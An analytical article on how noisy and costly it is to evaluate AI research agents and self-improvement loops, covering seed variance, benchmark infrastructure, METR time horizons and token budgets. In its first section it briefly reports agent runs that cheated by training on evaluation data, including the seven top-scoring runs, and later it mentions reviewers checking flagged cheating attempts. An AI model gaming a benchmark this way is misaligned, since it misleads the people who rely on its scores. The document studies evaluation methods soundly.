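A loop meant to improve an AI research agent has to measure how well the agent does research. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents rewrite the training code of a program that predicts whether a flight will leave late. Each agent could run up to 40 experiments before submitting its final version. The score was the chance that the trained program would rank a late flight above a punctual one, measured on a million flights the agent had never seen. The original code scored 0.7148.

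The researchers ran six pairings of agent software and model 52 times each. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' average scores. In comparisons based on three runs each, the weaker pairing scored higher 28% to 44% of the time. Reliably detecting the differences between the agents would take about 39 to 113 runs of each. A larger model raised the average score by 0.0091, but the smaller model would still score higher 28% of the time in a comparison of one run each.

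Almost all of this noise came from the agents' choices, since retraining a finished predictor changed its score by only about 0.0002. That makes it easier to choose a good predictor than a good agent. Using separate data to pick the best of three runs raised the median score by 0.0081 over a single run. The chosen predictor remains better even if an agent found it by luck, but a lucky run doesn't make the agent better at its next task. A loop that modifies the agent itself therefore has to measure the agent's average performance.

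A run could also score highly by breaking the rules. Ten of the 312 runs did, for example by training on data meant only for evaluation, including the seven with the highest scores. The greedy rule, which keeps any candidate that scores higher than the incumbent, would favour such runs unless the loop checked for violations first.

Despite the noise, testing these agents properly would be cheap. In one comparison of agents on the same model, a run cost $0.08 with one agent and $1.86 with another, so 113 runs of each would cost about $220.

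### Differences between computers

An agent's score depends partly on the computers it uses. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six settings for memory and processing power. The model scored 6 points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting, which ended an attempt as soon as it exceeded the resources the benchmark recommends.

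Raising the resource limit to three times the recommended level cut the rate of infrastructure failures from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed, because most of the interrupted attempts would have failed anyway. With more resources than that, the score rose by almost 4 points because agents could then use methods that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, for example, some models begin by installing large software packages, which fails under a tight limit, while others write the mathematics themselves and need far less memory. On SWE-bench, where tasks use fewer resources, five times as much memory raised scores by only 1.54 points.

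These effects largely cancel if the incumbent and the candidate run under the same conditions, which a self-improvement loop can usually arrange. They are a bigger problem when people compare published scores, so Anthropic advises scepticism about leads below 3 points unless the setups match. Anthropic has also noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because of server traffic, though it hasn't measured the effect. A loop can guard against this by running both versions at the same time.

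When a benchmark's score depends on speed, grading itself adds noise. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), agents try to make existing programs run faster. Regrading the same submissions moved the score by about 1.5 points, while complete new runs had standard deviations of 2.5 to 4.4 points. Ten submissions changed between correct and incorrect, mostly because their numerical results were close to the error limit.

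Missing and broken tasks also make scores less reliable. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for its models o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure problems. A model that passed 70% of those 477 could score anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, which repeated runs can't fix. If the broken tasks always gave the incumbent and the candidate the same result, a test would need 43% more tasks to have the same power as one with no broken tasks.

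### Noise from training

Changes to how a model is trained are harder to test because training is random. A number called the seed determines the model's random starting values and the random order of its training data. Two models trained the same way except for the seed will score differently. Running a finished model on a benchmark many times gives a more precise score for that model, but it doesn't show how good the training recipe is. To test a change in the recipe, a self-improvement loop has to train several models with each version.

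*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured how much the loss, the average error in predicting the next token, varies between training runs of small models with 300 million parameters, using five models for each source of randomness. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both the starting values and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the starting values did, and 0.0072 when only the order did. Fixing either source therefore removes little of the variation.

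Seed noise can also exceed the error from a limited number of tasks. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe (further training of an existing model) and changed only the seed. The benchmark had 1,000 items, which implies a sampling error of about 3.4 points either way, and the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) cites an experiment that ran unchanged training code 693 times and estimated that a one-seed check would count about one in seven useless changes as improvements.

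Repeating the training becomes expensive as models grow. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained its 3-billion-parameter models on about 1.07 trillion tokens. It trained most configurations once and used three seeds only for the configuration its conclusions relied on most. *Signal and Noise* (2025) describes seed noise as too expensive to measure for large models and proposes the variation between the last few saved versions of a single training run as a substitute. This is much cheaper, but it doesn't directly measure how the results would differ with another seed.

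### The nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. METR (2026) counts 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

Because the final loss varies with the random seed, a single run below 3.28 doesn't count as a record. The rules in *Modded-NanoGPT*, the contest's code repository, require enough runs to show at the 1% significance level that the average loss is no higher than 3.28. If the true average were above 3.28, results this good would occur by luck less than 1% of the time.

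Another track of the contest counts training steps instead of time. *A Physical Response-and-Memory Model for Muon Optimization* (2026) gives its rule as a formula:

(3.28 − *L̄*) × √*n* ≥ 0.004

Here *L̄* is the average loss over *n* runs with different seeds. A single run must have a loss of at most 3.276, four runs must average at most 3.278, and sixteen must average at most 3.279. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs, which follows from the inverse-square relation. The rule is equivalent to a one-sided 1% test if the standard deviation between runs is about 0.0017.

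A record attempt from May 2026 shows how the test works in practice. djdumpling (2026), in *modded nanoGPT WR*, describes how three students tried a couple of dozen ideas, first with one run each and then with eight for those that survived. The one that worked was a small adjustable correction in the model's attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones. The students ran each version ten times:

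| Version | Training steps | Average loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous record | 1,440 | 3.27941 | 0.00145 |
| Previous record, shortened | 1,410 | 3.28316 | 0.00093 |
| With the correction, shortened | 1,410 | 3.27865 | 0.00105 |

Ten runs were more than enough to show that the correction made up for the missing steps, but too few to show that the new version had a lower loss than the previous record. The write-up lists a *p*-value of 0.0014 beside the 0.00076 difference in loss between the two versions, but, calculated from its averages, that value is for the comparison with the 3.28 target. The *p*-value for the difference between the versions is about 0.2, and detecting a difference that small would take more than 40 runs of each. The contest doesn't require this comparison, because a new version only has to reach a fixed target in less time, and running times vary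 little.

The rules waive the statistical test for changes that only make the software run faster, since those shouldn't affect what the model learns. Four records in a row, the 22nd to the 25th, used this exemption. The holder of the 24th later ran the test anyway, and it showed that their average loss was probably 3.281, slightly above the target. The organiser, Keller Jordan, thinks the cause was an earlier change to how the program rounds numbers, which Jordan had expected to help slightly. Given the noise in the students' runs, reliably detecting an error of 0.001 takes about 20 runs.

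AI agents have also had to pass these tests. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two coding agents did about 10,000 training runs on the track that counts steps, using about 14,000 hours of chip time. They lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. One intermediate result, at 2,950 steps, used 31 runs and only just passed the test. At the project's average chip time per run, those 31 runs would have taken about 43 hours.

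A contest can also exclude small gains. *Record submissions*, a rules page for OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest, requires a new record to improve the loss by at least 0.005, with evidence at the 1% significance level. Contestants with smaller improvements have to combine several to claim a record.

### Are typical gains larger than the noise?

The speedrun's history supports the assumption that gains shrink as a system improves. The times in *Modded-NanoGPT* show that the second through 20th records cut training time by an average of 13% each, and the 23rd through 41st by an average of 1.3%. *Aster* (2026) lists similar gains of 0.9%, 1.3% and 1.6% for three records set with AI systems.

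In the students' experiment, cutting training steps by about 2% raised the loss by 0.0037, so a 1.3% improvement corresponds to a difference in loss of roughly 0.0024. That is less than twice the standard deviation between runs, and detecting it takes about six runs of each version. A 13% improvement would be obvious from one run of each. Testing therefore now takes more runs, but it is still practical because each run takes less than a minute and a half.

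For coding agents, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* considers reported improvements of 2 to 3 points, often based on a single run. If single-run scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an agent with a change that has no real effect would beat the existing agent by at least 2 points about one time in six, and by at least 3 points about one time in thirteen.

Some newer models are more consistent from run to run, but not all. *EvoWeb* (2026) tested agents on 32 web applications, scored from 0 to 1, and ran several commercial models three times each. Among Anthropic's models, Fable 5 had a standard deviation of 0.004, compared with about 0.025 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. The scores of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 differed by only 0.001, while the gaps between tiers of models were 0.05 or more.

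The number of runs needed varies enormously between these comparisons. The following figures assume 80% power, a two-sided 5% test and a fixed set of tasks:

| Comparison | Standard deviation between runs | Gain or gap | Runs of each version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents on SWE-bench Verified | 1.5 points | 2 to 3 points | 4 to 9 |
| Larger model in Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's task | 0.0107 | 0.0091 | 22 |
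| Neighbouring tiers of models in *EvoWeb* | 0.025 | 0.05 | 4 |
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 in *EvoWeb* | 0.025 | 0.001 | about 9,800 |

A few runs are enough to distinguish tiers of models in *EvoWeb*. A self-improvement loop that makes many small edits between model generations would need far more runs to show which edits helped.

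## What happens to the cost of testing as tasks get longer?

The compute cost of a test is the number of rollouts multiplied by the cost of each one:

total cost = *n* × *c*

In the power formula, the number of rollouts, *n*, depends on the size of the gain and the noise in the scores, but not directly on the length of the tasks. The cost per rollout, *c*, does grow with task length. If a loop's typical gain halves while its tasks become ten times as long, a test needs four times as many rollouts and each rollout uses roughly five to ten times as many tokens, so the test costs roughly 20 to 40 times as much.

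Length also adds to costs that this product leaves out, namely elapsed time and the human work of writing, timing and grading tasks.

### Tokens per rollout

The five-to-tenfold figure comes from *More compute, more capability*, in which the UK's AI Security Institute examined 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 hacking challenges. For each task, the institute compared the time a skilled person needs with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it. The number of tokens rose in proportion to human time raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task ten times as long takes about five to ten times as many tokens. Individual tasks vary widely around this trend, and it may shift as models learn to solve tasks with fewer tokens.

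These are the costs of the cheapest successes. The evaluator also pays for failures, and an agent that can't solve a task may keep trying until it runs out of tokens. The evaluator therefore sets a token budget for each attempt, and a low budget looks like an easy way to save money.

Low token budgets make agents look less capable than they are, especially on long tasks. AISI estimated that the task length at which the best models succeed on its hacking challenges 80% of the time was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. About 8% of the tasks needed at least 10 million tokens. No model completed a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours with fewer than 30 million tokens. Extra tokens helped most where agents could check their own work, for example by running code. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model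 stopped improving within its usual budget.

A token budget that is too low can also hide the difference between two versions. Newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones did, so the measured growth in time horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. In a self-improvement loop, if an edit helps an agent recover from errors late in a long task, but the budget always runs out before then, the candidate and the incumbent will get the same score. More rollouts at the same budget won't reveal the gain. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens might, but it makes each rollout that reaches the limit 20 times as expensive.

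### What evaluations cost

Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects prices for agent benchmarks as of April 2026. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that runs many agents under standard conditions, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 rollouts. That is less than $2 per rollout, or about $490 to run one model on one of its nine benchmarks.

Benchmarks that imitate research cost far more to run. In PaperBench, an agent tries to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers, with 12 hours on a GPU for each. In MLE-Bench, an agent enters 75 past data-science competitions, with 24 hours for each.

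| Benchmark | Cost per rollout | One full evaluation | Eight repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard, one model on one benchmark | under $2 | about $490 | about $4,000 |
| MLE-Bench | about $73 | about $5,500 | about $44,000 |
| PaperBench | about $475 | about $9,500 | about $76,000 |

Running the whole Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times, for all nine models and nine benchmarks, would cost about $320,000. This would cut the run-to-run part of the standard error by a factor of about 2.8, but it would not reduce the uncertainty from PaperBench's choice of 20 papers.

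Length explains only part of the difference in price. The PaperBench and MLE-Bench figures are for versions of o1, an expensive OpenAI model from 2024. Hugging Face lists Claude Opus 4.1 at $15 per million input tokens and Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.10. The harness also affects the price. In one comparison, costs varied 33-fold between agent configurations on identical tasks. Paying more doesn't reliably buy a better result. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions for AI assistants, one agent scored 28.5% for $2,828 and another scored 57.6% for $1,686.

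For a large developer, one such evaluation is a minor expense, though academic groups can afford far fewer of them. Hugging Face puts the cost of training a leading model at $50 million to $100 million, and $76,000 is about a tenth of a percent of that. In a self-improvement loop, testing a hundred candidates with eight PaperBench runs each would cost $7.6 million, or 8% to 15% of the training cost.

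Falling token prices reduce these bills, but longer tasks raise them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that, among models released since 2023, the length of tasks the leading ones can complete has doubled about every 131 days. At that pace, tasks at the limit of the leading models' abilities become about seven times as long in a year and, by AISI's exponents, take roughly four to seven times as many tokens. The price per token would have to fall by the same factor each year to keep the cost of a rollout constant.

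Cheaper tokens also don't reduce the cost of running experiments. About half the cost of an MLE-Bench evaluation is for the chips on which the agent trains its models. In a more extreme case, testing one new model design on The Well, a collection of physics simulations, takes 80 training runs of 12 hours each, with five settings on each of 16 datasets. A loop that improves training methods has costs of this kind, and only cheaper or faster chips or smaller experiments can reduce them.

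### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time-horizon measurements show what happens when a benchmark runs short of long tasks. The curve that METR fits to an agent's results is logistic, falling in an S shape from nearly certain success on short tasks to nearly certain failure on long ones. METR gives the formula in a March 2026 note on the method's uncertainties. In a slightly rearranged form, it is:

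chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the agent's time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the agent's chance of success is 50%. Setting the chance to 80% and solving for *t* gives the 80% horizon, *h* × (1/4)<sup>1/β</sup>.

The curve is often shallow. The note puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Its figures imply an 80% horizon of a little over one hour, which makes β about 0.6. At that slope, the model should pass about 60% of 6-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks, so an error of 10 points in the measured success rate on long tasks can double or halve the estimated horizon.

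Errors of that size are easy to make with so few long tasks. In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and the number of tasks lasting 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. (Cotra's count of 19 is for software tasks that take more than 8 hours.) If a model passes half of 31 tasks, the standard error of its success rate is about 9 percentage points. The fit also uses the shorter tasks, but they can't show where a strong model begins to fail.

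Adding long tasks narrowed the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 1.8 to 21 hours down to 2.8 to 12 hours, but intervals widened again as models improved. The interval for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker says in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) that adding or removing a single task could have moved the Opus 4.6 estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and began to warn that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing suite.

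The estimates also depend on choices that the intervals don't cover. METR found that fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to just over 7, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of research tasks. The human times are uncertain too. When a researcher estimates a task's length without a successful human attempt, only about 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four of the true value.

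Most of these problems have little effect on long-run trends. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human completion times through to the results. Confidence intervals widened by 14%, but the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation. Models several years apart differ so much that even a noisy measurement separates them, but a self-improvement loop has to compare versions that are much closer together.

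On November 20, 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks than the old suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The ceiling METR reached in the spring was therefore a limit of one suite, and more work could raise it. At that rate of doubling, though, models will catch up in about seven months with a suite whose longest tasks are four times their current horizon.

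### What 31 long tasks can detect

A self-improvement loop only has to test whether the candidate beats the incumbent on the same tasks. This doesn't require estimating either model's time horizon, so errors in the human completion times don't matter, but the shortage of tasks still does.

Suppose a loop tests both versions once on each of METR's 31 long tasks, and they disagree on 30% of them. For a paired test with 80% power and a two-sided 5% threshold, the smallest detectable difference δ satisfies

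δ² = 7.85 × (0.30 − δ²) / 31

The δ² inside the brackets was negligible for small gains, but it matters here. Solving for δ gives about 0.25, so the candidate has to be about 25 points better, a net gain of about eight tasks out of 31. The bell-curve approximation is poor with so few tasks, and an exact calculation raises the requirement to about 27 points.

Whether the loop can make up for the missing tasks by repeating the ones it has depends on where the noise comes from. In the most favourable case, the candidate is better by the same amount on every task, and all the disagreement comes from chance in individual runs. Six runs per task would then reduce the smallest detectable difference to about 11 points, but would require 372 rollouts.

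METR's data suggest that repeating tasks often adds little precision to an agent's average score. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent with a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes always passed about a third of the tasks, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent has an even chance of passing each mixed task, running every task six times instead of once reduces the variance of its average score by only 28%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports a broader analysis in which an agent's repeated attempts at a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% predicted by the standard model, which treats the attempts as independent.

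With 30% disagreement and one run per task, detecting a 5-point gain takes about 930 long tasks, 30 times as many as METR had. Both versions have to attempt each task, so the test would cost nearly $900,000 at PaperBench's price per rollout. Detecting a 1-point gain would take about 23,500 tasks and cost about $22 million. A rich developer could pay that, at least occasionally, but nobody has written that many long tasks.

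### Writing, timing and grading

Part of the human work grows directly with task length. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that paying one person to complete a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. METR typically has about four people attempt each task, which would bring the cost to $32,000. Recruitment is also difficult because few experienced programmers can leave their jobs for a month to do a test.

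METR has measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. The earlier suite had only 14 long tasks but measured times for 6 of them. Nguyen and Fithian think the benchmark would be difficult to extend beyond its 30-hour maximum. They add that difficulty for AI systems may not rise with task length at the same rate for longer tasks as for shorter ones. For instance, tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI systems.

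A self-improvement loop can skip timing how long humans take, but it still needs tasks and a way to grade them. Both would be much cheaper if AI systems could produce good tests themselves. In an experiment included in METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff considered none of them useful. The experiment tested original evaluation designs, and models may be better at producing variations on existing tasks.

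Grading a short programming task usually means running a few automatic checks, but grading a long one can take nearly as much work as the task. PaperBench has 8,316 separate grading criteria for its 20 papers. Grading with o3-mini, a small model, costs about $66 per paper, but the stronger o1 would cost about $830, about twice the $400 cost of the agent's tokens. A cheaper version of the benchmark checks only the code, without running it. This cuts the grading cost to $10 per paper but doesn't show whether the results can be reproduced.

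People do some of the grading even when a benchmark has automatic scoring. After an agent finishes METR's tasks, software flags the attempts that may have succeeded by cheating, and several people review them. Falling token prices and faster agents don't reduce this work, but automated reviewers could if developers trusted them to catch the cheating.

### Elapsed time

METR runs each task six times, for a total of about a thousand rollouts. These run in parallel and could in theory finish in about a day, but METR says an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks in practice. Equipment breaks, some tasks need repairs, and reviewers have to check suspicious attempts. Most of the delay therefore comes from problems that better software and more staff could reduce, and a loop that tests hundreds of candidates on the same tasks would need only occasional repairs to the equipment and tasks.

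More machines can remove the delay from a large sample, but only faster agents can shorten the slowest rollout. According to METR, agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they write code quickly and partly because they take fewer steps. An agent that works four times as fast as a person finishes a 40-hour task in 10 hours. A loop that tests on such tasks can't complete a round in less time than that, whatever its budget, because each step depends on the results of earlier steps. METR excludes tasks that divide easily into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks rather than as a single 1,000-hour task.

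*EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark from ByteDance's Seed research group, has 134 tasks in science, software, mathematics and other fields. Experts spent an average of 57.2 hours on each. Agents work on each task for at least 12 hours, and can submit their work for scoring along the way and use the feedback to improve it. The main experiment gave five models three attempts at every task, which took about 24,000 hours of agent time, and longer runs brought the total to roughly 38,000. Run one after another, all these attempts would take more than four years. Running them in parallel could finish the main experiment in 12 hours, but the 72-hour runs would still take three days on any number of machines.

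Several short attempts can't replace one long one. On 17 of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 out of 100 when it worked continuously for 12 hours, and 36.1 when it made six fresh two-hour attempts and only the best counted. In the continuous runs, the agent was building on what it had learned earlier, so a loop meant to improve this ability has to include at least some tests long enough for the agent to use it.

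A loop can sometimes stop a long test early. The five models were in the same order after two hours as after twelve, and the first 6.5 hours were enough to forecast each model's average score for the rest of the run with a typical error of less than one point. But between hours two and twelve, GPT-5.4's lead over GLM-5.1 shrank from 3.7 points to 1.9, while Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 grew from 2.2 points to 2.9. Changes of that size wouldn't hide a large improvement, but they could reverse the result for a candidate that was only a point better. The forecasts also work only for averages over many tasks, since progress on a single task tends to come in sudden jumps.

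If the loop keeps testing agents on tasks at the limit of their abilities, the minimum delay grows as the agents improve. With a 40-hour time horizon and agents that work four times as fast as people, each rollout takes 10 hours. If each round has to wait for the previous one to finish, the loop can complete at most about 880 rounds a year. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will be about ten times as long after a year, so each rollout will take about 100 hours and the maximum will fall to about 88 rounds a year, unless the agents also become faster. Faster chips and models that need fewer steps would help, but when the task is to train a model, a faster agent still has to wait for the training to finish.

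## How much do today's self-improvement loops spend on testing?

In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang counted every token that agents used while working through a series of tasks. They separated the tokens used to do the tasks from the tokens used to improve the agent, and they call the second group the RSI tax. The series contained 105 changes to software repositories, in seven chains of 15, and the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, attempted every task under six methods. Each task's score was final before the agent could learn from the result.

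Three of the methods are self-improvement loops that test their candidates. Meta-Harness rewrites the code of the harness, EvoSkill writes reusable instructions called skills, and RRSI edits the harness under rules meant to discourage changes that help with only a few tasks. The other three don't test candidates. The Static agent never changes. ReasoningBank saves lessons after each task and looks them up later. Simple Reflection with Notes (SRN) keeps one note of at most 2,048 tokens. After every four tasks, the model reads excerpts from its failed attempts, rewrites the note, and starts using it immediately.

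The accounting divides the cost of improvement into three main parts. Verification means running the incumbent or a candidate on tasks the agent has already completed, to decide which version to keep. Exploration covers the analysis of past attempts and any extra rollouts made in search of ideas, and writing covers producing the new code, skill or note. The tokens count even when the loop rejects the change. These are the totals for both models and both sets of tasks, in millions of tokens:

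| Method | Average score | Tokens for tasks | Tokens for improvement | Share of improvement spent on verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 54.5% | 932 | 0 | none |
| ReasoningBank | 53.6% | 947 | 49 | 0% |
| Meta-Harness | 57.1% | 904 | 1,649 | 74.8% |
| EvoSkill | 55.4% | 933 | 2,103 | 78.1% |
| RRSI | 54.9% | 957 | 1,771 | 93.6% |
| SRN | 59.2% | 950 | 1 | 0% |

All three loops used more tokens on verification than on the tasks themselves. The agent with the note had the highest score in three of the four combinations of model and task set and tied with EvoSkill in the fourth. On average it used 65.6% to 71.0% fewer tokens than the three loops.

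Testing therefore accounted for most of the cost, yet the agent that skipped it did not score detectably worse. But the experiment could easily miss a small difference, because each method went through the tasks only once with each model. If two methods get different results on a fifth of their 388 attempts, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. SRN led Meta-Harness by only 2.1 points, so Meta-Harness could actually be a couple of points better. The two methods also differ in more than testing, since SRN writes notes and Meta-Harness writes code. Running Meta-Harness with and without its tests would show more directly what the tests contributed.

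### What a test on four tasks can show

The three loops spent a lot on testing in total, but each test was tiny. Meta-Harness and EvoSkill tested each candidate on the four most recent tasks, or on only two when DeepSeek worked on the repositories. Suppose an agent has an even chance of passing each of four tasks. A candidate that is no better will outscore the incumbent 36% of the time, and one that is 5 points better will do so 42% of the time, so the test barely distinguishes the two. If the two agents' results differ on 10% of tasks, a test needs about 310 tasks to have 80% power to detect a 5-point gain, nearly 80 times as many. The result is good evidence against running tests this small, but weak evidence about whether a larger test would be worthwhile.

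Much of the testing went to rescoring existing versions, because the test tasks changed at every update and new candidates had to be compared on the same tasks. By the paper's stage-by-stage figures, Meta-Harness used half of its verification tokens on the incumbent. EvoSkill, which keeps several earlier versions, used 70% of its verification tokens to rescore them. Without the rescoring, verification would have taken about 52% of EvoSkill's improvement cost instead of 78%. The original EvoSkill avoids rescoring by using a fixed set of test tasks, but reusing the same items leads to the growing bias that Hu and Tang measured.

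Some tests could not have affected any decision. After task 72 in one run, the incumbent harness had a perfect score on its four test tasks, and Meta-Harness accepted only a strictly higher score. The loop still used about 604,000 tokens to test a candidate it was certain to reject. In another run, EvoSkill retested three old versions and made two extra rollouts to look for failures to learn from. Both rollouts succeeded, so the loop proposed nothing after using 58 million tokens. Simple checks in the software could prevent both kinds of waste.

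Zhang, Li and Wang also found that 53% of the improvement cost for Meta-Harness, 38% for EvoSkill and 24% for RRSI went to harnesses, skills and notes that no later task used. Not all of this was waste, since it is useful to test a bad candidate and correctly reject it.

The number of tokens used for improvement looks especially large here because the agents had so few tasks left to do afterward. On Terminal-Bench with DeepSeek, Meta-Harness used 578 million tokens on improvement, about as many as it takes to run 280 tasks. That is a lot for an agent that only ever does 89 tasks, but it would be about 0.03% of the total for one that goes on to do a million. A developer whose product has many users could justify far more testing than these loops did.

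All six methods kept the models' weights (the numbers that training adjusts) fixed, so writing a candidate took few tokens and testing it used most of them. A loop that retrains the model for each candidate would also need a lot of compute for training, so testing might be a smaller share of the total. Token counts can also overstate the difference in cost. About 98% of the improvement tokens in Meta-Harness and EvoSkill were input, and providers often charge less for input, especially text that the model has recently processed.

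### Twenty-seven attempts to improve a harness

A developer also has to test whether a self-improvement method works, which can cost more than running the method. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, tested this on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games whose rules the player has to discover. Scores run from 0 to 100 and are higher when the player finishes levels in few actions compared with people.

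Each model began with a nearly empty code repository, wrote a harness for playing the games, and tried it on five development games. It then revised the harness twice, using records of its own play. The researchers tested all three versions on 20 other games that had no influence on the revisions. They ran nine pairings of model and reasoning effort three times each, for a total of 27 independent lineages (series of versions) and 2,025 games played.

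Between the first version and the last, the average score rose by 8.42 points on the development games but by only 2.80 on the others, from 24.54 to 27.34. The 95% confidence interval for the 2.80-point gain ran from −1.44 to 7.35, so the revisions may not have improved the average score on those other games. Fifteen lineages improved and twelve got worse.

The study was too small to settle the question. The changes in score had a standard deviation of 11.92 points across lineages, so the average of 27 had a standard error of 2.29. With 80% power and a two-sided 5% test, the smallest detectable gain is about 2.8 standard errors, or roughly 6.5 points. Detecting a true gain as small as the one observed would take

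*n* = 7.85 × 11.92² / 2.80² ≈ 142 lineages

Running 142 lineages, more than five times as many as the study had, would cost about $95,000 at the study's average of $671 per lineage. Detecting a 1-point gain would take about 1,100 lineages and cost roughly $750,000.

Another option is to test each existing version ten times instead of once. Lehmann and Vahdati estimate that this would add about $145,000 to the cost, but it would improve the study very little. When they ran one unchanged harness ten times, its scores had a standard deviation of 3.99 points. A change in score is the difference between two such noisy scores, so its noise variance is 2 × 3.99² ≈ 32. The total variance across lineages was 11.92² ≈ 142, so run-to-run noise would account for less than a quarter of it. The rest comes from real differences between the lineages, which repeated testing can measure but not remove.

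| Design | Cost beyond the original study | Smallest detectable average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 27 lineages, one evaluation of each version | none | about 6.5 points |
| 27 lineages, ten evaluations of each version | $145,000 | about 6 points |
| 142 lineages, one evaluation of each version | $77,000 | about 2.8 points |
| 243 lineages, one evaluation of each version | $145,000 | about 2.1 points |

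Even unlimited repeats would lower the smallest detectable gain only to about 5.9 points. This figure uses the noise measured in one harness, and repeats would help much more if the other harnesses were noisier. With a standard deviation of 8 points between runs, unlimited repeats could lower it to 2.1 points.

Repeat evaluations provide direct evidence that some lineages really differ. Two lineages used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the same reasoning effort, but one had gained 33 points and the other had lost 15. Three new evaluations of their first and last versions confirmed both results, with an average gain of 31 points and an average loss of 17. A third lineage had originally changed by about 2 points, and three new evaluations couldn't show whether it had improved or declined.

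Unlike the researchers, a working loop only has to decide whether one revision is better than the version before it, so differences between lineages don't matter. That decision still costs far more than writing the revision. In the study, a revision cost about $14 in model use to write and repair, while one pass through the 20 test games cost around $150. If every harness were as noisy as the one tested ten times, confirming a 5-point gain on those games would take about ten passes for each of the two versions. The total would be roughly $2,900, more than 200 times the cost of the revision.

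Playing the games cost $16,130, or 89% of the $18,129 spent on inference in the study. A loop would spend a different share on testing, since the researchers used most of the games to check whether the loop had worked. The models also used the five development games as material for their revisions.

Even a modest test seems useful here. The models could have kept an existing harness instead of revising it, but they never did. Lehmann and Vahdati calculated what would have happened if each lineage had kept whichever version scored highest on the five development games. The average gain on the other games would have been 4.53 points instead of 2.80, and five lineages instead of twelve would have ended up worse than they started. The advantage over always using the latest version would have been 1.72 points (95% interval 0.38 to 3.67).

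Choosing a version with four development games gave an advantage of 1.28 points over the latest version. The advantage fell to 0.69 points with two games and disappeared with one. This pattern fits the weak results that *The RSI Tax* reports for tests on two to four tasks. The researchers thought of this selection rule after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested on new lineages.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

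The Darwin Gödel Machine, described earlier, ran a longer search, whose 80 rounds on SWE-bench cost about $22,000. Zhang, Hu and colleagues estimate that running an agent on 60 tasks costs $350, or a little under $6 per task. At that price, $22,000 would cover about 3,800 rollouts, an average of 47 per round. Testing all 80 agents on 200 tasks each would have cost about $93,000. The search avoided most of that expense by reserving the longest test for the strongest agents.

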